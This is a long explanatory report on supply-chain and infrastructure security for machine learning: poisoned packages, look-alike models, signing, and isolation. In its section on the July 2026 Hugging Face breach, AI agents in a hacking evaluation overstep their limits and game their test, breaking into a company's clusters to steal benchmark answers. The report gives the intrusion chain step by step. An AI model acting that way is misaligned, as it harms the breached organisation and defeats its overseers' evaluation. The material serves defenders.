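In 2023, two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, obtained credentials they could have used to change PyTorch's releases. They got a trivial correction accepted, which made them recognised contributors. PyTorch's settings then allowed code from their later proposals to run on its machines without approval, which gave them a route to the credentials. They found a similar weakness at TensorFlow. They reported both problems privately and published their findings in January 2024, and no user received a malicious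 release from them.

### How much each defence would have helped

Pinning would have stopped the March attack at two points. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a hash, its pipeline would have kept running the earlier, clean scanner. Users who had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 never received the malicious versions.

The October figures suggest that many users did have some protection of this kind. Martin gives Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, or nearly 240,000 in the 104 minutes that the malicious version was available. So only about a fifth of the expected downloads were of the malicious version, and most of the rest were presumably of older ones. This estimate is rough because downloads vary during the day. As with the malicious models on Hugging Face, one victim may also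 account for many downloads.

The Docker labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious image for more than two hours, so even customers who had chosen "main-stable" out of caution got the malware. Customers who had named an exact earlier version avoided it.

Short-lived publishing credentials stop an attacker from stealing a token and using it elsewhere, as TeamPCP did in March. They don't help once the attacker controls the build process, because the registry then issues that process a fresh token. This happened at LiteLLM in October, and Ultralytics was already using such credentials, through Trusted Publishing, when its first two malicious versions came out. They are still worth adopting, since controlling a pipeline takes more work than copying a token. Projects that adopt them should also revoke their old tokens, which Ultralytics had not done.

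**Separating tests from releases** addresses the main fault in the March attack, when a scanner could read credentials it didn't need. With separate environments, the poisoned Trivy might still have stolen something, but not the PyPI token. Separation also addresses the problem at PyTorch, where strangers' code ran close to valuable credentials. Its weakness is that someone usually has administrator access to both environments. In October the intruder had that person's token, so keeping the release process in a different repository didn't help.

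**Delayed adoption**, often called a cooldown, means waiting a fixed time before installing a new version. A three-day wait would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. A one-week wait would also have kept LiteLLM from installing Trivy 0.69.4 before 24 March, five days after its release. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to add a cooldown, among other changes. A cooldown would not have helped people who used the component with the moved labels, because the version they asked for appeared to be old.

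Even if everyone used a one-week cooldown, attacks could still be discovered during that week, because security companies download and examine new packages without running them on machines that hold valuable credentials. But some attacks might be discovered later than they are now. McMahon discovered the March attack because he had installed a version that was less than an hour old, and a bug in the malware led to the discovery. More careful attackers might outlast a short cooldown.

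Having fewer dependencies also helps. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two PyPI packages, one of them the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company was unaffected because its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the library. This approach requires LiteLLM to write and maintain the connection itself.

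### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning a package to one version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or an earlier one until it had verified a newer release. In April, LiteLLM (2026) announced that a flaw in the code that checks users' keys let attackers send commands to the database. The flaw affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so users who had pinned 1.82.6 on LiteLLM's advice and not changed it since were vulnerable.

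Attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. A team that waits a week before installing each release could have installed the fix too late, unless its wait began before the disclosure. That was possible because LiteLLM released the fix before describing the flaw.

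An attacker who controls a release can exploit an exception for security fixes by calling the release a security fix. Since October, LiteLLM has instead given organisations fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing the details, because attackers can now use AI agents to work out a flaw from its public fix. Users without access to the registry have to wait for the public release, and until then they don't know that they are vulnerable.

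The hospital group could reasonably pin every package by its hash, wait a week before installing routine updates, and have someone read the security announcements each working day. That person could compare an urgent fix with the announcement and the public source code, then install it the same day. The main burden is that person's time, and a small data team may not have anyone to spare.

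## Names, signatures and records of origin

Pinning and waiting protect the hospital group only if its data scientist chose the right package. She asks for a package or a model by name, and the registry or hub sends whatever the current holder of that name has published under it. The holder may not be the person or company she expects.

### A copied page under a similar name

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face, published by an account called Open-OSS. The account's owner had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, and had added an instruction to download the files and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched malware that stole saved passwords, login cookies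 and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it checked file integrity.

The imitation reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, and its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked computer-generated, most of them a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people ran the script. Visitors who had never heard of Open-OSS had little except the description and these numbers to judge the repository by, and the attacker had probably faked both.

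Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that a second account had uploaded about two weeks earlier with nearly the same script. Some had names that suggested models from DeepSeek or Qwen.

A look-alike account can also deceive people who publish models. A case record in Prompt Risk DB describes a researcher who registered a company's name as an organisation on Hugging Face. Employees of the company found the account, mistook it for the official one and joined. If they had uploaded private models there, the researcher could presumably have accessed them.

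### Account names that change hands

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. When an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain that an attacker could register the abandoned account name, create a model with the same name as the old one, and receive the requests of every program that still uses the old name.

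Suppose the university laboratory that trained the hospital's starting model deletes its account. Programs that request the model then get an error, so their owners learn that something has changed. But if the laboratory transfers the model to another account before deleting its own, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirection ends, and the hospital's program downloads the stranger's model without interruption.

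Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When the services ran these models, the researchers gained access to the environment around them. On Google's service, that environment was a container with limited rights, but on Microsoft's, the access came with the permissions of the customer's deployment, which an intruder could have used as a way into the rest of the customer's cloud account. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

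Google now checks its catalogue every day and blocks models whose authors have disappeared. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying problem remained. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model. Hugging Face identifies versions by a hash, so an attacker who recreates the account can't recreate the old version, and the download fails instead of delivering a different model. The hospital could also keep its own copy, which would survive the deletion of the original, though someone would have to check for updates.

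### A public package in front of a private one

PyTorch publishes experimental builds every night on its own package index. In December 2022, the Linux builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch offered only on that index. Someone else then registered a package with the same name on PyPI. The installer gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's index, so people who installed a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December got the PyPI package instead. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* calls this technique dependency confusion.

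According to PyTorch, the package collected environment variables, keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. Wiz writes that everyone who downloaded a nightly build in those five days infected their machine, but PyTorch says the malicious code ran only if a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but Wiz notes that this claim is unverified.

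PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so nobody else could take the new name. Other organisations can do the same for their private packages, or set their installers to fetch those packages only from the private index. Pinning by hash would also have stopped this attack.

### Package names that coding assistants invent

Attackers can also register the package names that coding assistants invent, as described earlier. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

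In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from five leading models of 2026 and checked the packages they mentioned against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one such mention. These rates are similar to those of commercial models in 2024. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did worse than commercial ones in 2024 but no longer do.

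All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered just those could hope to reach users of any of the five. A registry could use the same list to reserve the names first. An earlier version of the study reported 127 shared names, but 26 of those were correct. In Python, the name a program uses for a package can differ from its name in the registry. For example, programs load the image library Pillow as PIL.

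Some evidence suggests that attackers use such names. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed, and someone published malware under another such name after Churilov's tests. This doesn't show that the attackers chose the names because assistants invent them, since some may have been hoping for ordinary typing mistakes.

It is not enough for an assistant to check that a name exists in the registry before recommending it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) finds that half of the package names that small, locally run models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or look-alikes. These would all pass a simple lookup. The finding also suggests that rates based only on missing packages, such as Churilov's, may be too low.

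The same paper describes a detector with a second check for names that do exist. If a name fails, the model tries again, and a second model may take over. This produced code without invented packages for 76% of 300 test prompts. Some of the prompts were designed to make the models invent names, which they did much less often in routine tasks.

### What each kind of record shows

In most of these cases the hub or registry worked as designed and sent the file it held under the requested name. A user needs other evidence to tell whether that file is the right one.

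A matching cryptographic hash shows that a file has the same bytes as one hashed earlier, but not who made the file or whether it is safe.

To create a digital signature, the publisher uses a private key to compute a code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key approved these exact bytes.

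A build attestation is a signed statement, usually from an automated build service, that a specific process produced a file from specific inputs, such as one version of the source code. It provides provenance, which is verifiable information about who made the file, from what and how.

A bill of materials lists the components that the publisher declares. The publisher can sign it, but the signature doesn't make the list complete.

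| Record | An attack it stops | An attack it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | An intruder replaces an approved model in the hospital's image store | The model was already malicious when the hospital approved it |
| Signature | A thief with the laboratory's upload token replaces its model on the hub | An intruder changes the model before the laboratory signs it |
| Build attestation | A thief with a publishing token uploads a package built on another computer | A contributor hides malicious code in the source that the build service uses |
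| Bill of materials | An intruder relies on a team not knowing that it runs a compromised package | A publisher leaves a malicious component off the list |

The entry for the bill of materials overstates its protection, because a list can't block anything by itself. But a company with complete lists could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 when that version turned out to be malicious, and quickly found every project that had installed it through another package.

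These records help only if someone checks them and knows what to expect. The owner of Open-OSS could have put a valid signature on the fake Privacy Filter, and only a user who knew which identity OpenAI signs with could have used it to detect the imitation. The user still has to trust a name, but one trusted identity can cover everything a publisher releases, and an attacker can't take over that identity by registering an abandoned account.

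### Valid signatures on malicious releases

Build pipelines often sign software automatically as their last step, so an intruder who gets in at an earlier step can have malware signed along with the legitimate code.

Attestations could have stopped only one of the two attacks on LiteLLM. If LiteLLM had published attestations in March 2026 and its users had required them, their installers would have rejected the version uploaded with a stolen token, because LiteLLM's pipeline hadn't built it. In October the intruder controlled that pipeline, so a signature from it would have been valid. The signature would also have been correct in a narrow sense, because LiteLLM's release process had approved the code it signed.

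An attestation that listed every input might still have exposed the October release, because the code came from a repository with a look-alike name. An installer could have compared that name with the expected one. But an attestation may name only the repository that holds the release instructions, which in this case was genuine.

If an intruder swaps a checkpoint during training, the pipeline will still sign the resulting model. The training job could reduce this risk by signing each checkpoint when it saves it and checking the signature before resuming from it.

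### How a publisher signs a model

Sigstore is a project that lets developers sign open-source software without looking after long-lived keys. A library built on it does the same for models. If the university laboratory used it, the process would be as follows:

1. The library computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and combines these into one hash.
2. A researcher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and typically expires after ten minutes.
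3. The library signs the combined hash with the key and has no further use for it.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.
5. The laboratory uploads the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model. The hospital's software recomputes the hash and checks it against them.

Proving that the log contains an entry does not require sending all the others. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left. For 100 million entries this takes 27 rounds, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A proof therefore needs only about 27 hashes.

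An intruder has no permanent signing key to steal, but can sign as the researcher by taking over her Google account. To detect this, the laboratory can watch the log for signatures that it didn't make. Website certificates have had similar logs since a break-in at the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar in 2011.

A signature from a separate account also helps if someone steals the laboratory's upload token. A thief with only the token could replace the model but couldn't sign the replacement as the laboratory. Researchers once found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens.

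Signing a model takes little computing time. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, takes up about 2.3 terabytes. Hashing it took 32 minutes on a powerful server, and the remaining steps took less than a second. For a model with 8 billion weights, the whole process took about a second and a half.

Few publishers have signed their models. Hugging Face has long allowed signatures with keys that publishers manage themselves, but research from 2023 and 2024 found them on fewer than 2% of models. PyPI dropped a similar option because few maintainers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Sigstore removes the work of managing keys, and a hub could remove most of the remaining work by signing every upload by default, since the publisher has already logged in.

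Publishers also have to decide what to sign. Arif and colleagues point out that existing signatures rarely cover templates and configuration. Signing the whole folder covers both, but not a wrapper that the user downloads from elsewhere.

### Why models are harder to verify than programs

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues) compares the supply chains of open-source software and open models. It lists eight threats to software, from an unauthorised change to the source code to the use of a compromised package. In its diagram for models, training takes the place of the build. A signature mainly protects the stage between the publisher's upload and the user's download. Evidence about the earlier stages is harder to get for a model than for a program.

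For some programs, a sceptic can rebuild the published source code and compare the result's hash with that of the distributed program. If they match, the program came from that source. Repeating the training of a large model, however, would cost about as much as the original run, and the new weights would often differ slightly even if everyone was honest.

Repeating a training run can produce a model with a different hash, partly because processors round their results, so the order of additions matters. Imagine a processor that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Many processors work together on a training run, and the order in which they finish can vary. The small differences build up over the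 run, so a mismatch between two hashes doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

Models are also harder to inspect than source code, where a programmer can read a change and ask what it is for. Fine-tuning may change billions of weights slightly, and a reviewer can't tell what any one of those changes does. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that no current tool can reliably detect tampering or backdoors in a model, even when its weights are public. Users therefore depend more on records of how a model was made than on checks of the finished file.

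Those records should include the training data, which many publishers keep secret. A publisher can commit to its data without revealing it by computing one hash from the whole list of training items and publishing it with the model. Later, the publisher can prove whether an item is on the list without disclosing the others. The hospital group could do this for a patient who asks whether it used her X-ray. In a test with 100 million items, the commitment took about a minute and a half to compute and each proof took tens of microseconds.

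The proof covers only the list, so a dishonest publisher could train on poisoned images and leave them off it. An auditor who saw both the data and the training could rule this out, and special hardware that certifies what ran on it might too. Researchers have also devised ways to prove mathematically that a publisher trained a model on the stated data, but these are not yet practical for large models.

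### Where flagged models end up

A user who can't inspect a model may look for a warning on its page. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* shows how often flagged models appear elsewhere. The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a Protect AI database had flagged by January 2026. They searched for their names in public code on GitHub and in Spaces, web applications hosted by Hugging Face, and used Hugging Face's records to find models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged ones.

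| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that also publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly containers |
| Models fine-tuned from flagged ones | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One example is a widely used model that classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other publishers had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four had switched to the safetensors format.

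The researchers also studied how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories load flagged models. They found 195 recurring patterns in the code, none of which checked a hash or verified where the model came from. Some patterns contained conditions, but these only chose which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the machine. Because the method looks for frequent patterns, it could have missed a few projects that do verify their models.

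They then looked for code that could trigger the specific problem a model had been flagged for, and counted 553 cases. In 272, the program used a loading function that offers no safeguard against code in pickle files. In another 261, a safeguard was available, but the programmer had turned it off or hadn't turned it on.

The last figure probably overstates the danger because it includes programs that call PyTorch's loader without mentioning the weights-only setting, which PyTorch now applies by default. The flags also come from automatic scans, which can raise false alarms. The study counts references in code and doesn't show that anyone ran a harmful model, so it is better evidence of missing checks than of compromises. It may also undercount use, because it leaves out private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run.

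### Whether users can be warned

For ordinary software packages, tools such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with public lists of known flaws and alert the owner. The study found no mature equivalent for models. Hugging Face displays its warning on the model's page, but a program that downloads the model by name doesn't display that page.

Hugging Face or Protect AI could warn some users today by searching GitHub for exact model names, as the researchers did to find the 5,040 repositories, and contacting the owners. The fine-tuned models are traceable because their publishers named the original. Publishers don't have to do this, and when they don't, a hash can't link the two models because fine-tuning changes the weights.

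The researchers suggest that functions that download models display a warning or ask for approval before fetching a flagged model. Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other frameworks rely on the same few Hugging Face functions, so one change there could reach all their users. The researchers also propose machine-readable vulnerability records, so that a warning about one model could also apply to fine-tuned versions, packages and applications that derive from it.

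Such warnings would need to be more accurate than those of most current scanners. Until they exist, the hospital group can keep a list of the models it uses, recording each one's exact version and the original model it was fine-tuned from, and have someone check their pages on the hub every week.

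## Servers, clusters and the barriers between workloads

The hospital group can refuse a file whose origin it can't verify, but a model hub has to accept files from anyone with an account. Hugging Face also opens many of these files on its own servers to convert uploaded datasets into a form that visitors can search. To stop a hostile file from harming anything else there, it relies on isolation boundaries, which are barriers meant to keep one workload, such as a program or a group of programs, from reaching another.

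### What neighbouring workloads share

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. Other programs can use these only through the kernel, so an intruder who takes over the kernel controls every program that runs on it.

A process is a running program. The kernel gives each process its own memory, but two processes that belong to the same user can usually read the same files, including any keys stored in them. A container, like the one that holds the hospital's training program, adds a separate view of the files and the network, but all the containers on a machine normally use the same kernel. A virtual machine works like a complete computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware among several virtual machines. A separate cluster has its own machines and its own scheduling software.

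| Boundary | What a workload has to itself | What it shares with its neighbours | What could let an intruder across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Memory | The kernel, and often the same user's files | A key in a file that both can read |
| Container | Memory, files and network settings | The kernel | A flaw in the kernel, or extra rights for the container |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | The hardware and the hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor |
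| Separate cluster | Machines and scheduling software | Often a company network, a cloud account and administrators' logins | A credential that works in both clusters |

The boundaries further down the table are generally harder to cross and more expensive to run. None of them does much to stop an intruder who has a working credential for the other side. If the hospital runs its training job in a virtual machine, a hostile package inside that job can't easily read another customer's memory, but it can still use the job's storage key to overwrite the hospital's checkpoints.

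### Why machine learning strains the boundaries

Unlike a document storage service, a machine-learning platform often has to run what its customers supply, such as training programs, models with their own Python files, and datasets with loading instructions. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between flexibility and security. A loader that follows each dataset's instructions can handle many kinds of research data, but it lets strangers influence what a production server does.

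Accelerators are expensive to leave idle, so providers often put several customers' work on the same machines. A container can't use a GPU without the driver, the software that operates the device, and the driver belongs to the host machine. The platform therefore has to make an exception and let some of the host's files and devices into the container. (Data can also leak through the accelerator's own memory, which is a hardware problem.)

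Workers, the server programs that process one job after another, also tend to hold broad credentials. A worker may need to fetch a dataset from one store, write the results to another and update a database. Least privilege would mean giving each job only the access it needs, but it is easier to give every worker one credential for all three systems than to work out what each job needs.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

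Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skill used uploaded datasets to break into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. They were looking for the answers to their test.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, while it was still investigating. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a detailed timeline published on 27 July, corrects parts of the first notice.

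The summary of Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of these took place on the Saturday, an average of more than five a minute. Not all of the actions were aimed at Hugging Face, because the total includes preparations on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. According to Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, the agents were inside the company's systems for two and a half days.

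### From a dataset to a worker

The agents got in through the program that processes datasets. It ran in pods on a Kubernetes cluster. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together, and the machine that runs it is a node. Each uploaded dataset came with a configuration that specified where to find the data and how to read it.

Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, says the agents first tried to make the worker fetch credentials from a cloud address. This failed because the worker had a list of permitted web addresses. The agents then used HDF5, a format for large collections of numbers. An HDF5 file can point to data stored in another file, and the agents' dataset pointed to files on the worker itself. The list of permitted addresses covered only remote addresses, so the worker read these local files and returned their contents as if they were data.

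This route gave the agents the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained secrets and tokens. According to the timeline, it only let them read files, although the first notice had described both routes as ways to run code.

Hugging Face could have prevented the disclosure by allowing the worker to open only the folder that held the uploaded dataset. An operating system can enforce such a rule, so it would work even if the programmers did not know about this HDF5 feature. Keeping secrets out of the environment variables would have made the disclosure much less useful. LiteLLM's build pipeline had the same weakness in March.

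The agents' other route let them run code. ZenML explains that one configuration field was supposed to hold the numerical position of some data within a file. But the worker evaluated the field as an unrestricted template in Jinja, the language used for chat templates, so the agents could put instructions there instead. Checking that the field contained a number would have stopped them, as would never evaluating templates from uploaded files.

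Both routes are conventional, because a program that converted uploaded office documents would have been just as vulnerable if it had followed references to local files or evaluated templates.

### From one worker to several clusters

With code running in one pod, the agents still had to get past the boundary around the pod and the boundaries between clusters. noze and ZenML describe how they did it, and an ordinary control was available at each step:

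1. The pod could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, a local address where a machine collects its own temporary credentials. The agents collected the node's credentials and used them to request tokens for other accounts in the cluster. A network rule that keeps pods away from the metadata service would have prevented this.
2. At 19:53 UTC on Saturday, they created a privileged pod, which is exempt from most of the usual restrictions on containers, and attached the node's own disk to it. This gave them full control of the node, and they spread to eleven nodes. Kubernetes can check every new pod against a policy and refuse privileged ones, which is called admission control.
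3. At 21:23, they used a key they had found to connect the node to the company's private network. The next day they could reach 181 devices on that network from their outside machine, with a key intended for automated build jobs. Keys that work only once, and a rule limiting which devices a build job may contact, would have blocked most of this access.
4. At 22:43 on Saturday, they used a stolen credential that had administrator rights in several clusters. It belonged to a shared connector that someone had mistakenly put in Kubernetes' most powerful group. If each cluster had had its own narrow credential, this one would have opened a single cluster at most.
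5. The cluster's stored secrets included the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so the agents could issue valid tokens of their own. A separate service can sign tokens on request without ever revealing the key.
6. A stolen GitHub credential allowed them to change the company's internal source code. They proposed a change in order to see whether the build pipeline would run their code, but according to ZenML the pipeline's rules blocked it. A read-only credential would have stopped them from proposing anything.

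Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the intrusion. ZenML reports that an AI system linked the alerts but failed to rate them serious enough to call the staff on duty. The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday, when presumably fewer people were watching.

Akamai, which sells security services, argues that no part of this chain would have surprised a security tester in 2015. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also calls the techniques mundane. This seems right, but a single fix still might not have stopped the intrusion. Most of the agents' actions led nowhere, and when the list of permitted addresses blocked them, they found another way in. Hugging Face, quoted in Willison (2026), says that AI agents can test more paths than earlier attackers and replace failed ones faster. A network rule blocking access to the metadata service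 might only have sent these agents back to the secrets they had already read. Separate credentials for each cluster would probably have limited the damage most, because they would have worked however the agents got into the first cluster.

### What the agents accessed

According to the timeline's summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggest they held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI agents exploit software flaws. The agents also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. noze adds that the agents read an internal database but didn't alter it, and that network records rule out a bulk copy.

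*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published by Swarm traces in September, reports that the agents also searched the company's staff messages on Slack. This doesn't contradict the timeline's statement about customer content, but it means the agents read more than datasets and server records.

Hugging Face found no changes to its users' public models, datasets or Spaces. Its published packages and container images still matched their expected hashes. It also found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate lines of work) in its source code, although the agents had been able to create them. A proposed change on GitHub normally requires a branch, so this finding may mean only that nothing unauthorised remained or reached a release.

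Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a bulk copy in the logs doesn't show that nothing left the company. In this case, the agents sent the output of their commands back through Hugging Face's own public interface and through datasets they controlled. Blocking all traffic to unfamiliar sites would not have caught this, because the traffic went to Hugging Face.

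### Repairs

Hugging Face closed both routes into the worker and stopped evaluating templates in dataset configurations. It blocked every pod from the metadata service and gave each cluster its own credentials. According to the first notice, the company rebuilt the compromised nodes, but ZenML later reported that it rebuilt the compromised core clusters entirely. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

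Replacing the stolen credentials was difficult because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they copied. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after it recovered the agents' encryption key. Replacing only the credentials visible in the logs would have left about three quarters of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face replaced all its keys and tokens, even for clusters the agents had not directly accessed.

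The company tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### Ray and the trusted network

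The agents had to find a flaw before they could run code at Hugging Face. By contrast, Ray, an open-source framework that distributes work across a cluster, has for years run programs for anyone who could connect to it. Users submit work through an interface called the Jobs API, which originally had no login.

In 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. According to Oligo Security, Ray's maker Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but not the fifth, a missing login, which it considered a feature. BeyondMachines explains that Ray's designers assumed users would run it only inside a strictly controlled network. This is a reasonable position for a program designed to run other people's code. Anyone who can submit work to Ray is supposed to be able to run anything, so the owner has to control who can connect.

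Critics reply that many owners don't have the network Ray's designers assumed. Sec.Today's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, a repost of Oligo's 2024 report, says that many ready-made setup files on GitHub make Ray's control page accept connections from every network the machine is on, which can include the internet. A team that uses one of these files may therefore expose its cluster by accident.

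From September 2023 to March 2024, attackers exploited this in a campaign that Oligo Security calls ShadowRay. SecurityWeek reports that they broke into hundreds of clusters and stole data from running AI systems, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Many of the clusters ran Ray with full administrator rights, so the attackers could also access connected cloud services. They installed cryptocurrency miners on most of the clusters. Oligo reports thousands of compromised servers, which is consistent with SecurityWeek's figure because a cluster contains several servers.

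Attackers were still exploiting the same weakness in November 2025. BeyondMachines describes two waves of a new campaign, ShadowRay 2.0. The attackers distributed their code through GitLab in the first wave, which ended on 5 November, and through GitHub, a similar site, in the second, which began on 17 November. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were accessible from the internet, compared with a few thousand during the earlier campaign. The attackers had not necessarily broken into all of these servers.

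Anyscale has since moved closer to its critics' position. Ray 2.52.0 can require a token from anyone who submits work, but this is off by default and the owner must turn it on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists that default as a separate vulnerability and says that Anyscale plans to require tokens by default in a later version.

The Hugging Face breach supports the critics on this point. The agents joined the company's private network with a key they had found, and any service there that trusted every connection would have accepted theirs. Requiring a token would stop an intruder who has only reached the network, though not one who finds the token in a worker's environment variables.

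The agents also used an exposed interface to gain control of the outside machine from which they attacked Hugging Face. A customer of the cloud provider Modal ran an online service that executed C programs submitted to it, and the agents took it over, gaining full administrator rights. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, reports that Modal's own systems were not compromised. The service was meant to run code, as Ray is, but it let strangers' programs contact the rest of the internet.

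### Unsafe code copied between inference frameworks

An inference framework is software that loads a model and uses it to answer users' requests. Large models need several processors or machines, so parts of the framework must exchange messages. Many frameworks use a messaging library called ZeroMQ, which includes a function that turns an incoming message into a Python object by reading it as pickle data, which can run code as it loads.

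In 2024, Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on connections that required no authentication. Anyone who could reach such a connection could run code on the server by sending a message. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

Oligo Security then found almost the same code in other frameworks and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Programmers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, for example, begins with a note that its authors adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's server borrowed from both. By November 2025, the projects had responded as follows:

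| Framework | Maker | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a check that the sender knows a shared secret, May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with a data-only format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
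| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | No fix |

Meta's and Modular's fixes are the most thorough because they stop malicious messages from running code, whoever sends them. NVIDIA's check blocks outsiders, but an intruder who controls one machine in the cluster may be able to read the shared secret there and use it to attack the others.

The usual tools for tracking dependencies also miss copied code. If SGLang's developers had installed vLLM as a package, a vulnerability scanner could have warned them when vLLM's flaw became public. They copied the file instead, so someone had to notice the resemblance. Developers could record the source and version of every file they copy and check the original project's security announcements, though this takes discipline, especially in projects that compete on speed.

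Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in regular use. The count is a poor measure of exposure to ShadowMQ because many other programs use ZeroMQ safely. Oligo demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA's and Modular's frameworks but doesn't describe anyone using it against a real target, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than for Ray. Owners can protect an unpatched server by accepting ZeroMQ messages only from the cluster's internal network, though this again works only if that network is trustworthy.

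### Escapes from accelerator containers

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives a container access to a GPU. It runs on the host with high privileges because it has to bring the host's driver files and devices into the container. It also reads the container's image, which may come from an untrusted source.

In September 2024, Wiz disclosed a flaw in how the toolkit handled these files. The toolkit checked a file's location and then used it. A malicious image could change what the location referred to between those two steps, which gave the container access to the host's entire file system. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and the company released another in February 2025.

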